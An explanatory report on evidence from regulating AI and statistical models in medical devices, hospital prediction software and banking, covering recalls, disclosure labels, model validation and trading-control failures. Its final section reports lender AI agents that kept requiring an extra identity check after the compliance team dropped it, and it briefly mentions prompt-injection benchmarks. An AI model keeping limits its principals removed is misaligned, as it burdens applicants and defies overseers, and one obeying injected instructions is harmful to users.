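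Early recalls are more informative, because a trial before sale would have had a decent chance of catching a fault that appears within months. Lee and colleagues found that 79 of the 182 recall events (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate that earlier research found for 510(k) devices in general. This could partly be because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall. But the team also used a method that allows for the age of each device, and estimated that 3.4% of devices have a recall within one year and 8.2% within five. By that estimate, about two-fifths of the devices recalled within five years had their first recall in year one.

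Most faults that never lead to a recall don't appear in these data. Lee and colleagues couldn't count software updates that makers didn't label as recalls. Ren and colleagues found no problem report or safety notice for 826 of the 903 devices. Some of those devices surely work well, but the lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because makers had recalled 22 of the 826, half of all the recalled devices. Another 25 devices had European safety notices but no matching report in the American database. The researchers matched records by the names of makers and devices, and may have missed some matches.

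Among the problems with recalled devices that reached the databases, the most common kind was staff using the software differently than the maker expected. A premarket test on stored scans involves no staff, so it can't reveal this kind of failure.

The larger limitation is that both studies compare only devices that the FDA had already let through. If the agency turned away products that would have harmed patients, that benefit wouldn't appear in recall counts. The studies can therefore help show whether the FDA should ask for more evidence, but not what would happen if it asked for none.

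Ren and colleagues compared devices under slightly different rules within the American system. Some makers may report malfunctions in grouped summaries, while others must report each one separately. The hazard of recall was about half as high under the stricter reporting rule, but 1.67 times as high for devices that only the FDA, and not outside reviewers, can review. The researchers attribute the first result to stronger evidence requirements and the second to riskier devices. The intervals for both estimates include no effect, and the raw recall rate was lower for the devices that only the FDA can review than for the rest (4.1% compared with 5.5%). Together, these results don't support either side.

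### Europe before and after a stricter law

Europe's Medical Device Regulation, which began to apply in May 2021, requires more clinical evidence and more monitoring after sale than the earlier rules did. Researchers could in principle compare AI products from before and after the change, but the evidence that makers submit isn't public, so they have counted published studies instead.

van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for peer-reviewed papers on 100 AI products with the CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the EU. They found none for 64 of the products. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, repeated the survey with 173 products on sale in March 2023. By then 66% had at least one paper, up from 36%.

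Much of the increase came from products that were already on the market. Among the 85 products in both surveys, the share with a paper rose from 39% to 81%. Papers accumulate as a product gets older, whatever the law requires, so this rise may not be due to the new law. The surveys' figures imply that about half of the 88 newer products had a paper, which is still higher than the 36% found in 2020.

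We can learn little about the regulation even from those newer products, because few of them arrived after it. Companies brought 44 new products to market in 2020, 24 in 2021 and only 4 in 2022, the first full year under the new rules. Antonissen and colleagues think the likely causes were a saturated market and the cost and complexity of the new certification process. If the regulation did cause part of the drop, a count of products can't show whether it kept out weak products, good products from small companies, or both.

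The quality of the published research barely changed between the two surveys. Both grade papers by what they measure. The lower levels cover whether the software works technically and how accurate it is alone, and the higher levels cover whether it helps radiologists, changes treatment, improves patients' health or saves money. In both surveys, fewer than a quarter of the papers reached the higher levels. The share of prospective studies fell from 19% to 16%, and the share independent of the seller fell from 49% to 45%, though both changes could be due to chance.

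The evidence is somewhat better when counted by product instead of by paper. The share of products with at least one study of their effect on diagnosis, care or costs rose from 18% to 31%. Antonissen and colleagues also mention two large studies of AI in breast cancer screening, MASAI and PRAIM, that appeared too late for their survey, but they note that such research remains concentrated in breast imaging.

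### Generative AI and a proposed trade

The FDA is considering whether to ask for less evidence before sale and more afterwards. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, covers devices that produce text or other open-ended output. The paper is neither guidance nor a proposed policy.

The American health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA hasn't yet authorised any generative AI device, but an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025 might count as one. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account of the FDA's paper by the consultancy Innolitics, describes how the product uses a language model to talk to patients but follows a fixed protocol for medical decisions.

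A tool that detects one disease on X-rays has a limited job, so a maker can test it on a few thousand images. A chatbot can receive almost any question and may answer the same one differently the next day. The FDA therefore suggests treating these devices a little like doctors, who qualify without being tested on every case they might meet. A device would first go through a broad set of standard tests, called benchmarks. The maker would then check it under more realistic conditions, for example by running it silently alongside normal care, having actors play patients, or, for some devices, running a prospective study.

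The benchmarks would cover AI security as well as reliability. One tests whether an attacker can make the device act outside its approved use, including by prompt injection (hiding instructions in text the model reads). The recall studies contain almost no evidence on this kind of failure.

The amount of evidence a maker needs would depend on how far the device directs or takes action and how bad the consequences of a wrong answer could be. Recommending a cream for poison ivy would rank low. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital would rank high, even with "talk to your doctor" added.

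The most contentious idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale if makers monitor their devices more closely afterwards. Makers could repeat the benchmarks regularly, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 500 conversations and has 10,000 conversations a month. A trial of 300 conversations would more likely than not contain no dangerous advice. If clinicians review 200 conversations each month after launch, they will find the first dangerous answer after two and a half months on average, by which time the chatbot will have given dangerous advice about 50 times. A benchmark of 1,500 conversations would have a 95% chance of revealing the problem before launch, but only if the test questions resembled what patients ask.

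Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model on one group of patients, while monitoring finds failures that nobody could have predicted. The example and the recalls over unexpected use partly support this argument. But Innolitics also says that the cost of premarket evidence can bankrupt companies before they reach the market, and such companies are its clients.

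The paper has drawn more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two-part risk ranking to guide how much evidence a device needs, but opposes using it as a new classification system. The Chamber worries that makers would design products around category boundaries instead of actual risk. It also wants tests of specific tasks rather than general "competency", which makes sense if a device that scores well on medical knowledge can still miss an emergency.

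Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are looser than they should be. Owens thinks sellers are responsible for making sure their products keep working, but says this is "not always happening". Many generative devices will run on a general-purpose model that another company controls and can update at any time. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models with the agency, and asks how device makers could detect and respond to updates.

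Relaxing review before sale in exchange for monitoring afterward only works if the monitoring happens. In an earlier consultation on how AI devices perform in real use, patients asked for stronger reporting after sale, but MedTech Dive reports that industry groups and companies opposed universal monitoring requirements. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, a critique on a law firm's blog, Lenz (2026) adds that the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade, although its guidance on other devices already allows it. Lenz also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers, while the ideas for premarket review appear to fit within existing processes. The FDA might therefore be able to relax its demands before sale sooner than it could enforce the monitoring meant to compensate.

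## Hospital prediction software: does disclosure change practice?

Much of the prediction software in American hospitals never goes through FDA review. It comes with the electronic health record system, and the company that sells that system often builds the models too. Hospitals got many of their models for predicting deterioration or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, this way. The developers still have to supply the 31-fact label described earlier, but only until late December.

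Most hospitals now use tools like these. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal brief by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), reports that 71% of hospitals in a national survey used predictive AI connected to their record system in 2024. Of those hospitals, 80% had models from their record vendor, and more than 90% used models to predict what would happen to inpatients.

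The industry therefore has two regimes, one with review before sale and one that has relied mostly on disclosure. Researchers can't simply compare failure rates between them, because the FDA's recall records cover only devices. They can still study whether disclosure changed what hospitals do.

### Which software counts as a device

Under the 2016 law, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions, which Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out:

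1. It doesn't process medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

On January 6, 2026, the FDA published guidance that changed how it reads the third condition. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave a single recommendation was a device, and so was software for urgent decisions. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option makes clinical sense. It has also stopped treating all software for urgent decisions as a device.

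But the FDA still requires review of software that gives a single answer about an urgent event. A program that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours needs review, while one that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can now avoid it.

The hospital's deterioration model would probably still count as a device if it showed one risk score for the next few hours. If it listed several possible explanations for a patient's condition, with the evidence for each, it might now be exempt from review even though the decision is urgent. If it read the signal from a heart monitor directly, it would fail the first condition whatever it displayed.

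On this reading, many of the unreviewed models in hospitals seem to have needed FDA review. They may have gone without it partly because developers first decide for themselves whether their products are devices. FDA guidance also only states how the agency interprets the law, and companies can disagree.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known test of such a model predates the disclosure rule. Epic, the largest American seller of hospital record systems, had built a model to warn staff of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals were using it. Sepsis can damage a patient's organs within hours, and early antibiotics improve the chance of survival.

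Andrew Wong and colleagues, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Their results work out as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| Model raised no alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

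The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Most of the correct alerts were of limited use because doctors had already given the patients antibiotics in good time. Only 183 alerts were for patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics promptly. Staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find one such patient.

Epic had reported that the model would give a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 76% to 83% of the time. In Michigan it did so 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A hospital can reduce false alarms by raising the score that triggers an alert, or catch more cases by lowering it, but neither change would improve the 63% figure.

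The study covered only one health system, Michigan's, and tested an old version of the model. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 figures are therefore a poor guide to the revised model, but they do show how much a developer's accuracy figure can differ from the accuracy a hospital gets.

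The overhaul came after an outside test and much bad publicity, though the timing doesn't prove that these caused it. No disclosure rule prompted the change.

It isn't clear that a label would have warned buyers. It would presumably have carried Epic's own accuracy figures, which may have been honest but too high for Michigan. A careful buyer might have noticed a lack of independent testing. But the hospital had to check the model against its own records to learn that it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases there.

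### What hospitals say they do

Many hospitals say they do such checks. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports on a study of more than 2,400 hospitals in 2023, led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota. Among those that used predictive models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias.

Chang and colleagues have figures for both 2023 and 2024, and they separate hospitals that test all or most of their models from those that test only some or a few:

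| Hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least a few for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested at least a few for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Monitored all or most models after installation | not asked | 58% |
| Monitored at least a few after installation | not asked | 79% |

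The study led by Nong seems to have counted only hospitals that tested all or most of their models, so its 61% and 44% should be compared with the brief's 71% and 57%, not with 82% and 74%. By that measure, testing rose considerably in a year. But more than a quarter of hospitals still didn't report testing most of their models for accuracy, and more than 40% didn't report monitoring most of them.

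The average hides a large gap between hospitals. These are the shares that tested all or most of their models for accuracy:

| Type of hospital | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a group of hospitals | 66% | 76% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% |
| Urban | 65% | 75% |
| Rural | 57% | 60% |
| Uses the leading record vendor | 69% | 80% |
| Uses another vendor | 53% | 52% |

The gap between hospitals in a group and independent hospitals grew from 22 to 35 percentage points. The small fall among independent hospitals could easily be due to chance, but they clearly didn't share in the improvement. Only 31% of independent hospitals tested most of their models for bias, half the share among hospitals in a group.

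Money and expertise probably explain much of this. The study led by Nong found that hospitals with high operating margins and hospitals that built some of their own models were more likely to test. A hospital that buys all its software ready-made has fewer people who know how to test it, and its patients may also differ from those the developer had in mind.

Hospitals that used models to predict what would happen to inpatients were the most likely to test locally, while those that used them for billing or outpatient follow-up were less likely to. This difference makes sense if it reflects how dangerous a mistake would be, although a model that wrongly classifies an outpatient as needing no follow-up can also do serious harm.

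All these figures are survey answers about practice, the second step of the ladder. The person answering is usually the hospital's chief information officer, who has some reason to make the hospital look careful. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. The researchers adjusted for differences in size, location and other characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for the possibility that people proud of their hospital's testing were more likely to respond.

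A hospital could report a model as "tested" after anything from a brief spreadsheet check to a study like Michigan's. The survey doesn't cover what the tests found, or whether the hospital changed or removed a model as a result. In 2024, 15% of respondents didn't know how many of their models the hospital had tested for accuracy, and 21% didn't know how many it had tested for bias.

Only 3% of hospitals said that no person or committee was accountable for evaluating models, and 66% had a committee or task force specifically for predictive AI. Setting up a committee is evidently easier than monitoring most of the models it is responsible for, as the paperwork view would predict.

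### What the disclosure rule asked for

Hospitals answered the 2024 survey between April and September, before developers had to supply the labels, so reading them can't have caused the rise in testing. Some hospitals may, however, have been preparing for the rule, HTI-1, which ONC (2024) had published that January. A further rise in 2025 wouldn't have been good evidence that the labels worked, because testing was already increasing without them.

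The rule was meant to help users judge whether an algorithm was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe, according to the government announcement in Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. Software certified under ONC's voluntary programme supported care at more than 96% of hospitals, so the rule reached almost all of them.

The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health-technology association, explains that the software had to let a limited group of users add or revise information on the developer's label. A hospital could, for instance, have put the result of its own accuracy test next to the developer's figure.

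Besides disclosure, HTI-1 required developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools and publish information about how they did so. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, this part was a management rule. But HTI-1 set no minimum accuracy and did not require hospitals to read a label or test a model.

A label can still be useful if few people read it. Suppose 100 hospitals buy a model. No doctor or nurse opens the label, but purchasing committees read it at 40 of the hospitals. Ten of those committees notice that the developer trained the model on patients very different from their own, and five of those ten hospitals test the model and change its alert threshold. The label has then improved practice at five hospitals.

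The number could also be zero. A hospital that spots a problem may have no alternative, since few would replace their whole record system over one weak model. Independent hospitals probably have the most to gain from the information, but they have fewer staff to act on it.

### The argument over repeal

In December 2025, ONC proposed ending the labels, which had been compulsory for less than a year. Healthcare Dive (2025) quotes the agency as saying it had "no publicly available evidence" that the rule had helped patients, for example by getting rid of untested algorithms or leading hospitals to test models on local data.

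According to the California Department of Justice's February letter opposing the repeal (2026), ONC also argued that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to use the labels. ONC said it knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened or changed one. It also thought the rule was unfair to certified developers, because other companies selling similar AI didn't have to comply, and that removing it would encourage innovation.

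One year without an evaluation doesn't show whether the labels worked. According to California, the agency supported its doubts about the benefits only by pointing to the absence of published research, so it cited no study that had looked for a benefit and failed to find one. Any record of someone opening a label would also be in a hospital's or vendor's own system, where the public can't see it.

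The evidence from California mostly concerns what hospitals want. In 2022, the state's attorney general began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic disparities in the decision tools they bought. Many said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and hospitals generally knew little about how vendors built their models. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias.

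The letter also cites the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, which collected more than 150 responses from its members. About 90% rated transparency as important. But members of a coalition on responsible AI are likely to say that, and their ratings don't show whether they would use the information. The coalition's introduction of its own version of the labels in 36 health systems is more useful evidence, since some hospitals evidently think the labels are worth having without a federal rule. California doesn't say whether any of them tested or dropped a model as a result.

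One of California's examples shows how disclosing a single fact could matter. A 2019 study in *Science* examined an algorithm that chose patients for extra care, using past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A buyer who learned that the model predicted costs rather than illness might have seen the problem before running any test.

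California also cites the Texas attorney general's settlement with a healthcare AI developer accused of making false claims to hospitals about its products. It says the case shows that poor information makes it hard for hospitals to evaluate a tool, and argues that the government should improve the labels instead of abolishing them. This example helps California's case less, because a developer willing to mislead its customers could also mislead them on a label, so someone would need to check even the improved labels.

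Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the labels. Some commenters said the real readers were the hospital's purchasing, governance and safety teams, not clinicians. That answers the claim that clinicians are too busy to read them, but not the agency's remark that it had no evidence of administrators using the labels either.

The agency's argument about busy clinicians is also hard to reconcile with the FDA's legal test, which exempts some software from device review partly because a professional can examine the basis for its recommendation. If clinicians can't make sense of a description of the model, we should doubt how well they can judge its advice on a busy ward. The two kinds of information are different, since a label describes the model in general, while the FDA's condition also concerns advice about a particular patient. The new FDA guidance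 asks developers to put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the reader, which would also have been a reasonable way to shorten a 31-item label.

### What the final rule removes

ONC completed the repeal on October 26, 2026, in its HTI-5 rule, though it dropped many of its other planned cuts. It had proposed to remove 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, but Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that it removed only 14 and revised seven.

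Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, confirms that the rule also repeals the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools and to review those practices regularly. A developer can monitor a tool for declining accuracy even if no customer reads its label, so the complaint that nobody reads the labels is not an argument against this duty. The programme's basic privacy and security requirements remain, so the repeal mainly affects reliability.

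The $1.55 billion in the title is the government's estimate of the savings from the whole rule, mostly for developers, so it doesn't show what the labels alone cost. It also doesn't appear to include what hospitals may spend finding out the same facts themselves.

ONC holds that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. But the FDA doesn't review many of these tools, and the January guidance removed more of them from review. The anti-discrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use factors such as race, sex or age. California argues that identifying them will be harder without labels, which showed hospitals what went into a model.

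A Medicare pilot gives a rough idea of what officials can learn by checking AI directly. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, is using AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, obtained through a lawsuit. According to these records, officials sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors in the first three months over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials.

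In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI hadn't. Some of those may not have been errors, because a system might be set up to pass every doubtful case to a human. These are also insurance decisions, not bedside warnings. Still, officials can learn something from the comparison about how the system performs in use, which they couldn't learn from a truthful description of its training data.

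Hospitals can still use their contracts to ask for the 31 facts. Nonalgorithmic advises them to do so, and to ask again whenever the developer updates a model. A large hospital group can probably insist on getting the facts. Independent rural hospitals have less bargaining power and are also the least likely to test a model themselves.

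## Banking: does supervising models make them reliable?

American hospitals can choose whether to test the models they buy, but large American banks have had much less choice. From 2011, supervisors expected these banks to test their important models, including those they bought, and to keep checking them for as long as they used them. Banking is therefore a good place to look at whether continuing oversight makes models more accurate.

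The most detailed study of approved models found that they underestimated defaults when a low estimate saved the bank money. The study covers traditional statistical models in Germany, and nobody seems to have published comparable figures for modern AI in banks.

### One credit model under the 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk in April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. A third federal regulator adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied on models that underestimated how many investments could lose value together, and too few people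 inside the banks had questioned them.

Suppose a bank builds a model to estimate the chance that a small business will default on its loan within a year. Under SR 11-7, the bank first adds the model to an inventory, with its purpose, owner and known limits, so that the people who check models know it exists.

Validators, who neither built the model nor use it, then examine its design and data and test it on loans that the developers didn't use. For example, they might find that the developers used only loans from years of economic growth, and that the model predicts a default rate of 2% for loans from 2009, when the actual rate was 5%.

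The validators' finding matters only if someone acts on it. SR 11-7 therefore called for "effective challenge", meaning that critics need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get them fixed. If the head of lending can overrule the validators, a faulty model can stay in use even after they report the fault.

Once the model is in use, the bank monitors it by comparing predictions with results. If the bank has 10,000 loans and the model predicts 200 defaults, chance alone would usually produce about 170 to 230, so 260 would be a warning. In practice the range is wider, because businesses tend to fail together in a recession.

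An accurate total can also hide errors. Suppose the model predicts 20 defaults among 1,000 restaurants and 180 among 9,000 other businesses, but the real numbers are 60 and 140. The total is 200 either way, yet restaurants default three times as often as predicted. The bank also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so monitoring is better at catching a model that underestimates risk than one that overestimates it.

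SR 11-7 set no maximum error rate. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, it was a management rule, so a lot depended on whether banks wanted accurate answers.

### When a low estimate saves money

Supervising banks' models does not always make them reliable. A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, which is more expensive than deposits. Under international rules that Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could calculate how much capital each loan needed using its own models, if its supervisor approved them. Loans with a lower predicted chance of default needed less capital.

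In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used German loan records to test whether this affected the predictions. They concluded that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. The figures below come from a 2015 draft of the same paper.

Of the 1,603 German banks in the data, only 45 applied to use their own models. These were the largest banks, and they moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time over several years. Before a bank could use a model to calculate its capital requirements, it had to have used the model internally for at least three years and shown that it didn't over- or underpredict defaults. While a portfolio was waiting for approval, the bank still estimated each borrower's chance of default, but the estimate didn't affect its capital requirements.

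The researchers could therefore compare two sets of predictions from the same banks between 2008 and 2012:

| | Prediction did not affect capital | Prediction affected capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted default rate | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 1.9% to 2.6% | 2.1% to 3.0% |
| Average interest rate | 7.7% | 8.9% |

The approved models underestimated the default rate in all five years, by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. On 50,000 loans, that means 250 to 500 more defaults than predicted. The predictions that didn't affect capital were about right in the first year and slightly too high afterwards.

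The two sets of loans weren't identical, but the most obvious difference should have favoured the approved models, because banks started with the portfolios they had the most data on. The researchers also looked at companies that borrowed from two banks, where only one bank's estimate affected how much capital it had to hold. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, and the estimate was lower at the bank that could reduce its capital this way.

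The interest rates suggest that the underreporting was deliberate. If a bank believed a loan was safer, it should have charged less for it, but these banks charged more. A bank with few competitors might also charge more, so Behn and colleagues ran a further check. Under the capital formula, lowering a risk estimate saves the most capital when the borrower is already fairly safe, and the underreporting was greatest for those borrowers.

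Loans under the new system required much less capital. Banks had to hold capital equal to 8% of their loans after weighting them for risk. The average weight was 61.6% for loans outside the new system and 49.0% for those inside it, so €100 million of loans required about €4.9 million of capital outside the system and €3.9 million inside it. Low predictions don't explain the whole gap, because regulators had deliberately set lower requirements for the new system to encourage banks to join.

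The German study is good evidence about how models performed in real use. It shows that official approval, yearly validation and on-site audits didn't stop banks from producing flattering numbers when it benefited them. It doesn't show that supervision makes models worse in general, because supervisors oversaw every bank in the comparison. I expect supervisors to have an easier job with fraud-detection models, because a bank loses money when its model misses a fraud, but the study can't test that.

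*Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) found a similar problem in the models banks use to measure trading risk. Officials can check these models much faster than credit models. The bank estimates a daily loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, and everyone can count the days when it loses more. Under the rules that applied for most of the study, a bank's required capital was based on three times its estimate, and the multiplier could rise to four if losses exceeded the estimate too often.

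Even after the maximum penalty, a bank that underreports its risk can need less capital than if it had reported honestly. Suppose an honest estimate would be $100 million, which requires $300 million of capital. If the bank reports $60 million instead, it needs only $180 million, or $240 million with the maximum penalty. The supervisor can also make the bank revise its model, so the deterrent depends largely on whether the supervisor uses that power.

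Sizova studied 17 American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2019. Banks that had underreported risk more often were less likely to report switching to a model that required more capital. After the US changed its rules in 2013 to capture trading risk better, American banks' reported risk fell by 35% and cases of underreporting rose by 50%. Sizova concludes that the penalties were too weak, but that better supervision could reduce the problem. A quick, inexpensive test evidently isn't enough if a company can profit from failing it.

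### Two controls that existed and failed

A company's control can also satisfy a rule on paper but fail when it is needed. Two trading accidents are well documented because regulators published their findings.

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker, not a bank. From 2011, the SEC required brokers like Knight to have automatic controls that blocked erroneous orders and orders above preset limits, and to review those controls every year. In the summer of 2012, a technician copied new trading software to only seven of Knight's eight servers. When the market opened on August 1, old code on the eighth server began sending orders continuously. Knight made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million.

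According to the SEC's 2013 order, Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades ended up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Its systems also sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered the figure in the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. British rules required firms that trade by algorithm to have limits that prevent erroneous orders. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order but let the other $189 billion through to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

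The trader's screen had listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader could override them. Citigroup had no limit that would have rejected the whole order. Two British regulators fined the firm a total of about £62 million in 2024. One of them had been pressing it for several years to improve its trading controls, but hadn't got the weakness fixed in time.

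Knight's files showed a $2 million limit, but an inspector who sent an oversized order through a copy of the system would have found that the limit did nothing. The same test would probably have exposed Citigroup's missing limit. However, Citigroup's other controls did stop more than half of the order, and nobody publishes a list of the mistakes that such controls stop completely, so we can't estimate how often controls work from two famous failures.

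None of these cases concerns modern AI. The German banks used conventional statistics, and both trading accidents involved ordinary software and human error. The cases are useful mainly as evidence about how companies and officials behave.

### Evidence that checking helps

The German study itself offers some support for validation. The banks' predictions were fairly accurate when they didn't affect capital, so the banks were able to build and maintain a decent model, and their internal checks may have contributed. But the study has no group of banks that didn't validate their models, so it can't show how much the checks helped.

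A change of supervisor can make a difference even without new rules, as happened when savings banks around Texas lost theirs. Europe made the opposite change when it created a single supervisor for its large banks. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) found that banks under the new supervisor had to increase their capital. This suggests that officials can challenge numbers that make a bank look safer than it is. It doesn't show that the models improved, because a bank can meet a higher requirement by adding a margin to a bad prediction.

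American supervisors also claim some success with computer systems in general. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. OCC (2024) attributed part of banks' relative resilience to years of supervisory pressure. The agency was judging its own work, and it didn't compare banks with similar companies without such a supervisor. It also reported that a third of the large banks it supervised had a poor rating for information technology in August 2024, compared with about 4% of all its banks. Examiners were evidently willing to give bad marks, but many large banks still had serious weaknesses after years of oversight.

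No published study appears to have compared the accuracy of American banks' models before and after SR 11-7, or of models that did and didn't go through validation.

### What changed in 2026

On April 17, 2026, the federal regulators replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the basic ideas of validation, challenge and monitoring, but leaves banks more room to decide how to apply them:

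| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who validates | Generally people who neither built nor use the model | The rigour of the review matters more than how the bank organises it |
| How often banks review a model | At least once a year | It depends on the model |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | Keeping one is "common industry practice" |
| Generative and agentic AI | No exclusion | Excluded |

The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it can apply to smaller ones that rely heavily on complex models. It still covers non-generative AI, so it would cover the small-business credit model at a large enough bank. In an urgent case, the bank could use the model before validation if it took extra precautions, such as limiting the model's use.

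The regulators had already adopted a general policy in 2021 of not criticising banks for departing from guidance, so their promise not to do so here is less of a change than it seems. They can still act against violations of the law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk.

If examiners find that the people who validate a bank's credit model report to the head of lending, they have to show that the arrangement is dangerous before they can criticise the bank. It isn't enough that the guidance recommends independence. This could be an improvement if it makes examiners spend less time on missing documents and more on bad models, but it could also force them to wait for losses before they can insist on a change.

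American Banker argues that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges its AI agents, even though the guidance no longer covers such agents. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senator thinks these policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

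Two guides for examiners have since filled part of the gap. State supervisors published one of them in September, as Pape reported, and it matters most for smaller banks. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the state supervisors' association, CSBS, counts 3,472 state-supervised banks with $8.38 trillion in assets, an average of about $2.4 billion. Most of them must be far below the $30 billion line.

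The federal guide followed on November 4, in the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence, following an executive order this autumn, and doesn't mean machines that are smarter than people. The OCC notes that the framework is more relevant to generative and agentic AI, because the April guidance already covers other kinds.

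The framework has sixteen components, including permitted uses, human oversight, cybersecurity, performance monitoring, testing and documentation. Examiners should consider how AI affects the risks a bank already manages, such as bad loans and operational failures, rather than treat it as a separate category of risk.

The framework also recommends judging an AI system by the damage it could do rather than by how sophisticated it is. A simple agent that can initiate payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts. Knight's accident supports this approach, since its faulty code was neither new nor sophisticated but could send orders straight to the market. For riskier uses, the framework suggests tighter limits on what the system can do alone, more human oversight and more independent validation.

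Schroeder (2026) writes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that the framework isn't legally binding, but that banks usually follow such guidance closely. The framework is too new for anyone to know whether it has changed how banks use AI.

### Agents inside a regulated lender

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) gives an idea of what examiners might find. It describes a deployment of AI agents that checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. Before the agents, a typical case took two or three days. Afterwards, about four in five cases were finished the same day, and the rest went to human reviewers, who took up to a week.

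The lender's most serious failure, which involved no attacker, was that its agents kept requiring an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores after the compliance team had dropped it. A person still had to approve the new policy before the agents could use it, a safety control meant to keep bad policies out. Internal auditors found the problem, which the agents' own monitoring had missed. An independent check therefore caught an AI error, although the error made the lender too cautious, not too lax.

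Auditors also found that the agents' activity logs couldn't be matched to individual applicants. American law requires lenders to give accurate reasons when they refuse credit, so they need to know what influenced each decision. To meet this requirement, the lender attached a case number to every step an agent took, which meant modifying all the software tools the agents used.

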